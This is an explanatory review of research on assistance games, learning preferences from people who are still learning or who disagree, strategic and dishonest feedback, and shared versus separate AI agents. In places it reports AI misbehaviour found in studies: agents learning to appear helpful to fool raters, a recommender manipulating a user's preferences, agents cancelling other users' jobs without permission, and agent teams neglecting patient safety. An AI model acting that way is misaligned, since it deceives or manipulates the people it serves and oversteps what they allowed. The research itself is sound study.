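Training on ratings usually ends before the agent works with the person it will help. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters can be fooled, so the agent may learn to look helpful instead of being helpful. An agent trained to produce one highly rated response at a time also has little reason to ask questions when the goal is unclear.

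In an assistance game, the agent's reward depends on the person's actual goal, so it gains nothing by deceiving them. The agent stays uncertain about that goal and revises its belief whenever the person acts, so the person doesn't have to stop and give a rating. For example, if the agent builds a wall too high and the person removes a block, the correction is evidence about how high that wall should be, and probably about the other walls too.

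Training still needs a program that can score the agent against the true goal, so designers have to supply a realistic collection of goals and a correct reward for each. If a person wants something outside that collection, the agent may never consider it.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Assistance games in earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$, using a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*. A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one. The plans come from houses that people designed, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

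The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a clone of human players. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned that placing blocks loses points. The shared reward also changed with the clone's actions, which made it harder to isolate the effect of the assistant's own actions. In some versions, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

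Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by self-play. One neural network reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: which actions are promising, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each position, and what the person will do next. A tree search then uses them to plan:

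1. The program picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that look valuable or that it has seldom tried in the search.
2. It samples the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that the network considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, where the network estimates the remaining reward.
5. It uses the result to update the value of every action on the way there, then starts another simulation.

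After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions it chose most often during the search. If the network gives a block a probability $p$ of being correct, placing it earns $2p-1$ points on average. Placing a block with an 80 per cent chance of being correct earns 0.6 points on average, while placing one with a 40 per cent chance loses 0.2, so the assistant has a reason to wait until the person's actions make the plan clearer. It needs to know much less about the plan to dig the foundations than to add the decorations.

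The network improves by playing with the clone. It learns to match the search's choices and to predict the rewards, the clone's actions and the true plan, which the training program can access. The table shows results for 1,000 games with new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Clone's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
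| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well in testing without the tree search, so the search mattered mainly as a way to train the network.

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, because after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the remaining wrong blocks.

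The imitator was a weak baseline, because the researchers had only nine recorded games with a human helper to train it on. They didn't test an assistant trained on ratings, partly because it is hard to judge a single step such as moving left instead of up. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work at this scale, but not that they work better than training on ratings.

### How accurate must the model of the person be?

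The main objection to AssistanceZero is that it needs a simulated person to practise with. If the simulated person differs from real ones, the assistant will misinterpret what real people do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning alone, and three were clones trained on up to 18 recorded games played by five people. The other three used piKL, which plans ahead while staying close to a clone's choices. The table shows both reinforcement learning models and, for the clones and piKL, the versions that used all the recordings.

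| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions | House built in 10 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models trained only for reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The clone predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. piKL predicted people nearly as well as the clone and built at close to human speed.

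The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL generally did best, and those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. Only one assistant, trained with piKL, was then tested with people. Its success shows that 18 games can be enough to build a useful model, but the size of piKL's advantage with real partners is unknown.

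Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to chatbots, with a language model prompted to act as a user who has a hidden task, and possibly trained further on real conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that this extra training matters. They trained copies of a small language model as assistants, using different simulated users. The simulated user had a goal that the assistant had to infer from the conversation, and other language models scored the result.

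In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a model role-playing a user did no better than the original assistant, winning 51 per cent of comparisons. The assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58 per cent. On a separate benchmark of real requests, a larger fitted simulator produced a better assistant, but larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. The role-playing models were too cooperative, and their messages were too well organised. Realism helped most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on understanding what the user has in mind.

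### A person who is still learning

Even a model that predicts a person's current behaviour may be misleading if she is still learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who treats her early choices as expert behaviour will think she likes every kind she tried.

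They first assume only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average enjoyment approaches what she would get from always watching her favourite kind of film. An observer can then identify her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she watched last. The observer's total loss exceeds the person's loss while learning by at most 1, on a scale where the best film is worth 1 and the worst 0.

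No method is guaranteed to learn anything about such a person's preferences beyond her favourite. If she watches only thrillers, she may dislike everything else, or she may enjoy all films equally and have settled on thrillers by chance. Her viewing record will fit both explanations however long it gets. A recommendation system would therefore have no basis for choosing what to suggest if it ran out of thrillers.

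The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing partly at random, in the way that made payoffs recoverable in the stag hunt. If she eventually watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, then with a noise parameter of 1 a thriller is worth $\ln(60/30) \approx 0.7$ more to her than a comedy, and a comedy $\ln(30/10) \approx 1.1$ more than a documentary. Her early choices distort these shares, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the distortion fades if her estimates of what she likes converge quickly enough. The calculation works only if she keeps sampling every option and the observer knows the noise parameter.

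### Finding out by changing what the agent does

An agent that works with a person can learn more than one that only watches, because it can change the situation in which the person chooses. For example, a robot could block the shorter route to the left-hand pot for a day to find out whether a cook likes that pot or uses it only because it is nearer.

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a person who is both partner and teacher in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*. In their Maze-Maker task, two players move a cart around a grid of 49 cells to collect three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The person knows where the prizes are and steers. The agent doesn't know where they are, but it controls the doors and can open two at a time. At the start of each episode, it commits to a policy for the doors, which amounts to designing a maze. The person's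 route through the maze is evidence about where the prizes are.

If the person responds optimally and the agent can change the environment freely, a single well-chosen environment reveals the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. With less control, the agent can narrow down the possible rewards over several episodes. After each episode, it picks a reward that fits everything the person has done so far and plays the best policy for that reward, so it tries to help while it is learning.

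When the person makes mistakes, the agent estimates the reward and the amount of noise in her choices together. Planning also becomes harder, because the agent's actions in one part of the maze affect how attractive the person's options look elsewhere, and so how often she makes mistakes there. As a result, there may be no policy that is best from every starting point. The researchers instead used an approximate planner, and found that allowing for the person's mistakes reliably improved results.

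In simulations with optimal and noisy partners, agents that kept changing their policies learned much more than agents that watched repeated responses to one policy. The partners were all programs that knew the agent's policy in advance. A person wouldn't know a robot's full policy, and might find it exhausting to work with a robot whose behaviour changes every day.

### When both partners are learning

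*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which neither player starts with a good policy. In each round, the person has a new preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

The assistant's policy attaches one response to each of the person's actions. For example, the assistant might fetch onions when she reaches for the pot and chop lettuce when she reaches for a bowl. The policy works like a menu, from which she picks whichever response suits her that day. A new response adds less when the menu already has many good ones, and problems with such diminishing returns have efficient approximate solutions. In the long run, the new algorithms earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have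 earned. Guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable under a standard assumption.

The proof also suggests that the person should change her plan rarely, so that the assistant has time to learn what her actions mean, and that the assistant should adapt quickly when she does change it. Learning is faster if they agree on a code for announcing changes. But the guarantee holds only if the person follows a particular algorithm, which few people would do, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a household robot often can't.

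The preferences in this game can change from round to round, but they can't depend on what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier play.

### Preferences that the agent can change

The original assistance game has a fixed goal, so a robot can't make its job easier by changing what the person wants. But people's preferences do change, and an assistant that talks to someone every day may influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the agent's actions change the reward function.

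In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. If the system maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, the second step cancels the initial loss, and the total over ten steps is 800. The best policy under this objective is therefore to convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

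Using only his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, the system will keep showing them to him and have no reason to help him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

The rewards alone don't determine which preferences should count. The same rewards could also describe influence that might seem welcome, such as a teacher getting a reluctant pupil to enjoy reading. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order some. Refusing would override what she wants now, but ordering the food would defeat the purpose of her earlier request.

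Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an agent should serve, and found faults in all of them. Some reward influence that people would object to. Others are so cautious that in many situations the agent can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest aiming for compromises that people find acceptable, since people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of the best way to do it. Weighing a person's earlier wishes against her later ones resembles weighing the wishes of different people, except that the agent's own actions affect the later wishes.

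## How can agents learn from several people who want different things?

Suppose ten housemates share a kitchen robot that can cook one of two dinners. Six slightly prefer dinner A, which is worth 0.5 more to each of them than dinner B. The other four strongly prefer B, which is worth 3 more to each of them than A. Even with this information, the robot would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences.

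### What pooling does

The simplest method puts everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fits one reward model. If the housemates always pick the dinner they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

If each person's less preferred dinner counts as zero, A is worth an average of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ per person and B is worth $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. The pooled model picks A despite its lower average because people's answers show which dinner they prefer but not how strongly.

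Occasional mistakes would make the answers more informative. If each housemate followed the Bradley-Terry model, the six would pick A about 62 per cent of the time and the four would pick it only 5 per cent of the time. A would then win 39 per cent of the comparisons, and the pooled model would score B 0.44 higher than A. Weak preferences count for less here because people who hold them contradict themselves more often. People who are tired or confused also contradict themselves more often, so their wishes would count for less too.

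Adding up utilities, the numbers for how much each dinner is worth to each person, assumes that they are comparable between people. Choices alone can't establish this, just as they couldn't reveal the scale of the hunters' payoffs in the stag hunt, so a designer has to impose a common scale. For example, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives everyone's utilities the same total. Under that rule each housemate contributes 1 to their preferred dinner, and A wins again, by 0.6 to 0.4.

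Adding an option can also reverse a pooled model's ranking of two others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose the robot can also cook dinner D, which the six like least and the four rank between B and A. If every pair comes up equally often, B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with D, an average of 70 per cent. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the other two. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

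Some answers may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing these raters may reduce noise, but it also excludes anyone who is honestly torn.

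### Keeping disagreement visible

Datasets often don't record who gave which answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method therefore learns a range of possible rewards instead of one, so that a designer can see where people may disagree. The data still have to contain signs of disagreement. If ten housemates each answer one anonymous question about A and B, a 60–40 split could mean that six want A, or that all ten are nearly indifferent. Asking each person several questions would distinguish these cases.

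If the designer knows who made each comparison, the program can fit a separate reward model to each person's comparisons. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for teachers with conflicting aims. It then trains six policies, each with different weights on the teachers' predicted rewards. The policies share one store of experience, and the program recalculates the rewards for everything in it after each round of questions.

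The researchers tested LEMUR on simulated robots, with programs acting as teachers. In a running task, one teacher put more weight on speed and the other on saving energy. The researchers scored the results on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the same method trained on the teachers' true rewards gets 1. LEMUR scored over 0.9 for both teachers, even when each put 90 per cent of the weight on a different aim. In a hopping task, it achieved between 81 and 97 per cent of the return from training on the true rewards.

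Each teacher's score comes from whichever of the six policies suits that teacher best. So the set contains a good policy for each teacher, but it may not contain one that is good for both. LEMUR doesn't learn how to weigh one teacher against another, so someone has to choose a policy from the set.

Pooling the two teachers' comparisons led to almost no progress in any of the four tasks, and so did training one policy on the average of the two learned rewards. The second failure is surprising because LEMUR's own policies also train on weighted averages. The shared experience may explain some of the difference, since removing it hurt LEMUR's performance more than any other change the researchers tried.

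Two of the researchers also taught the running robot themselves, each giving 200 comparisons in under half an hour. This shows that the method can work with human answers, although both teachers knew what it was meant to do. Every LEMUR test had a single agent, so the results don't cover teams.

One person can also have conflicting aims. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets a judge answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. This answer shows where the aims conflict, which a forced choice would hide.

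### Three views of a fair choice

Suppose the robot can offer the housemates a compromise, dinner C, instead of D.

| Dinner | Worth to each of the six | Worth to each of the four | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

Maximising total utility selects B. One argument for this is that strong preferences should count for more than weak ones. Another is that someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten housemates would expect to get the most from B. However, B gives six people nothing they value, and the result depends on the assumption that the two groups' numbers are on the same scale.

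A rule that protects the worst-off person selects C, the only dinner that is worth something to everyone. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, applies this rule by maximising the lowest utility among the people who give feedback. The rule prevents a majority from sacrificing a small group, which matters most when the group can't leave. But one person who is very hard to please can determine the outcome, and a tiny gain for that person can outweigh large losses for everyone else. The rule also requires comparing people's utilities to find out who is worst off.

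A majority vote selects A, which beats both B and C by six votes to four. Voting needs only rankings, so nobody has to decide whether one person's 3 is really larger than another's 0.5, and each person has the same influence. But the same six people can outvote the other four every night.

The robot can be fairer over many dinners than in any single one. If it cooks A on six days of the week and B on the seventh, every housemate averages 0.43 a day, which is more than C gives the worst-off person. Someone still has to decide how to divide the days between the groups fairly.

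### Misleading demonstrations

Each of these rules relies on people reporting their wishes honestly, but people may get a better result by lying. In the Borda example with dinner D, the six can make A win again by claiming to prefer D to B. B's average then falls to 40 per cent, while A's stays at 60. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate, such as picking the option that beats each of the others in a direct vote, if such an option exists.

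People can mislead an agent with demonstrations too. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) studied this in a revised version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. A multi-principal assistance game extends the one-person assistance game to several people, each with a private reward. The agent tries to maximise the total of their rewards, or some other measure of the group's welfare, while each person tries to maximise their own. The agent's goal no longer matches any one person's, so people may have a reason to mislead it.

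Suppose two owners show a robot how to divide its time between cooking and cleaning, and the robot copies the average. The first owner cooks for 30 per cent of the time. The second wants the robot to cook for 70 per cent of the time, but if she demonstrates that, it will cook for only 50 per cent. To get what she wants, she would have to cook for $2 \times 70 - 30 = 110$ per cent of the time. Her best option is therefore to cook the whole time, which brings the robot to 65 per cent.

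Fickinger and colleagues found that a program can compute such exaggerated demonstrations quickly, even when the robot uses a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. They compare the problem with what happened to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme examples.

A cleverer rule for combining the demonstrations can't solve the problem in general. A rule is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem, from voting theory, implies that a straightforward rule must let one person decide, allow only two possible outcomes, or choose randomly among rules of these two kinds. None of these is acceptable for a robot serving a household with many possible dinners.

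### When honesty pays

The theorem applies when a demonstration matters only through its effect on the robot. If people live with the results of their own work, lying costs them something. Fickinger and colleagues therefore suppose that person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau_R)\big],$$

where $\tau_R$ is what the robot does afterwards and $\beta$ is how much the person's own work counts compared with the robot's. In a choice with one step, let $M$ be the largest possible reward and $g$ the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. A lie costs at least $\beta g$ and can gain at most $M$, so honesty is always best if

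$$\beta > \frac{M}{g}.$$

For example, three housemates each make their own dinner. The robot then cooks whichever dish most of them made and picks at random if there is a tie. Ana values soup at 3, salad at 2 and stew at 0, and she expects the others to make salad and stew. If she makes soup, the three dishes tie and the robot's dinner is worth $(3+2+0)/3 \approx 1.67$ to her on average. If she makes salad, salad wins and the robot's dinner is worth 2.

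If she lies, she gains 0.33 from the robot's dinner but loses 1 on her own. She will therefore make salad if she cares only about the robot's dinner, but soup if both dinners count equally. Here $M = 3$ and $g = 1$, so once her own dinner counts more than three times as much as the robot's, she has no reason to lie under any rule, whatever the others do.

Smaller values of $\beta$ also help. In votes of this kind with three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues found that a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to lie in some situation when $\beta = 0$, but only a ninth do when $\beta = 1$. But in a simulated grid world with longer demonstrations, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when $\beta$ was above about 100. The result suits an agent that learns from people's daily work, but it offers little protection against dishonest demonstrations if someone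 trains a robot for an afternoon and then lives with it for years, because the robot's future behaviour then matters far more than the afternoon's work.

Honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. Suppose three dishes are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The second dish has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would make it when cooking for themselves. In Fickinger and colleagues' solution, people choose repeatedly, and the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. This leads people to reveal their second and third choices too. The robot learns their rankings but not how strongly they prefer one option to another, so it can still fall short of the best total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

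### What honest judgements cost

Judges who are paid to compare clips aren't affected by their answers in this way. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied people who give false answers to influence the final policy. One of their examples has two judges and two policies. If the judges were choosing a robot vacuum, one might care only about speed and the other only about quietness.

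| Policy | Speed | Quietness | True total | Apparent total if judge 1 triples the value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Honest answers lead to policy a. By exaggerating, the first judge gets policy b and gains 0.25, while the second loses 0.5. A judge who only makes comparisons can exaggerate by choosing the faster robot more consistently than their real preference warrants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, for a pooled model, a judge almost always gains more by exaggerating more.

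Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single dishonest judge can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad. They call a method strategyproof if honesty is every judge's best strategy, regardless of how the others answer. In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total for $k$ judges, again because it must either follow one fixed judge or choose between two fixed options. With ten judges who want entirely different things, following one of them achieves a tenth of what a good compromise would.

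One method leaves judges a small incentive to lie and applies only to a restricted set of problems. It estimates how much each judge values each feature of the robot's behaviour, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Suppose five judges value quietness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the last judge claims 100 instead of 10, the average rises from 4 to 22, but the median stays at 3.

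With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per judge, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the quality of the data. Four times as many judges halve the first term, but to stop the second from growing, each judge must then answer sixteen times as many questions.

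The guarantee requires that policies can adjust each feature independently. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that always makes more noise when it works faster, which is the kind of trade-off that makes people disagree. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. However many questions the ten housemates answer, the median person slightly prefers A, so the method would favour A even though B has the higher total. Adding judges shrinks the first term only if the median is close to the average.

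Payments can also encourage honesty. A designer could charge people for the harm their answers do to others. The first judge in the table would then have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25, so lying would no longer be worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes payment rules that make honesty worthwhile when nobody can check whether an answer is true. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts each worker's influence over time, so that honest workers end up with more influence or pay. These schemes suit a company that hires judges, but members of a family would probably not want to pay each other for truthful opinions.

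### One shared agent or one each?

Each person could have their own agent instead of teaching a common one, but the agents would then have to share whatever their users share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios, using agents built on language models. Either a single agent served everyone, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

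The scenarios came from four settings. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for running computing jobs overnight. In the second, four programmers share testing machines and can't all get their changes into a software release before the deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to rebook other patients to fit in urgent ones. In the fourth, people use personal assistants to place a group food order or book a trip.

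The table covers the first three settings. The scores for the computing budget and software release are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figure is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5, one agent | Claude Opus 5, one each | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent | Claude Sonnet 5, one each |
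|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Most of these failures weren't caused by agents fighting for their own users. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of 16. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, the user's request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read the message before it paid.

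Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A run can therefore have a high total score even when agents treated some users in ways those users would object to.

Simple changes removed much of the gap, but each setting needed a different one. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients on the same day and to act on information from any caller raised success to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, both higher than the shared agent. For the software release, telling the agents the release manager's order of priority and which change to drop raised the score to 97 per cent. For group orders, the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that the agent had to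 read its messages before paying. This fixed 73.1 per cent of the cases for Opus 5, compared with 45.5 per cent when they were rerun without the rule.

These results favour a shared agent when people trust it and nobody has worked out how separate agents should coordinate. But the simulated users stated their needs honestly, whereas real users of a shared agent that favours urgent requests have a reason to call theirs urgent. A shared agent also has to see everyone's information, and *Multi-user Large Language Model Agents* (2026) lists privacy and conflicts between users among the difficulties of serving many people. Separate agents let people keep information private and give each person an agent that represents only them, which matters more when their interests really conflict.

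Separate agents may also be less independent than they appear. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents based on the same GPT model choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip led most of the agents to crowd onto one road and raised the average journey from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so the outcome was far from a Nash equilibrium. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because people increasingly took the road the agents avoided.

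### Teams that lose sight of a goal

Dividing work between agents can cause problems even if they all serve the same person. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

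In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The client wanted the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 of them and spending an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to decide which mattered more.

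In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, more capable models didn't consistently have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

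Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data and less likely to notice that it missed cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault often lay outside their part of the work. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task.

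Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one programmer the responsibility for meeting them and the authority to change anyone's code. The study used only Claude models, and it treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. A client who cared more about cost might have preferred what some of the teams produced.

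A lead agent also helped in Paliskara and colleagues' computing setting, where groups of four and eight users scored higher than the shared agent once a lead ranked jobs by value. But giving an agent authority is easier in a team with one client than among agents that serve different people. Before a lead could direct the ten housemates' agents, the housemates would have to agree on a rule for choosing between dinners A, B and C.
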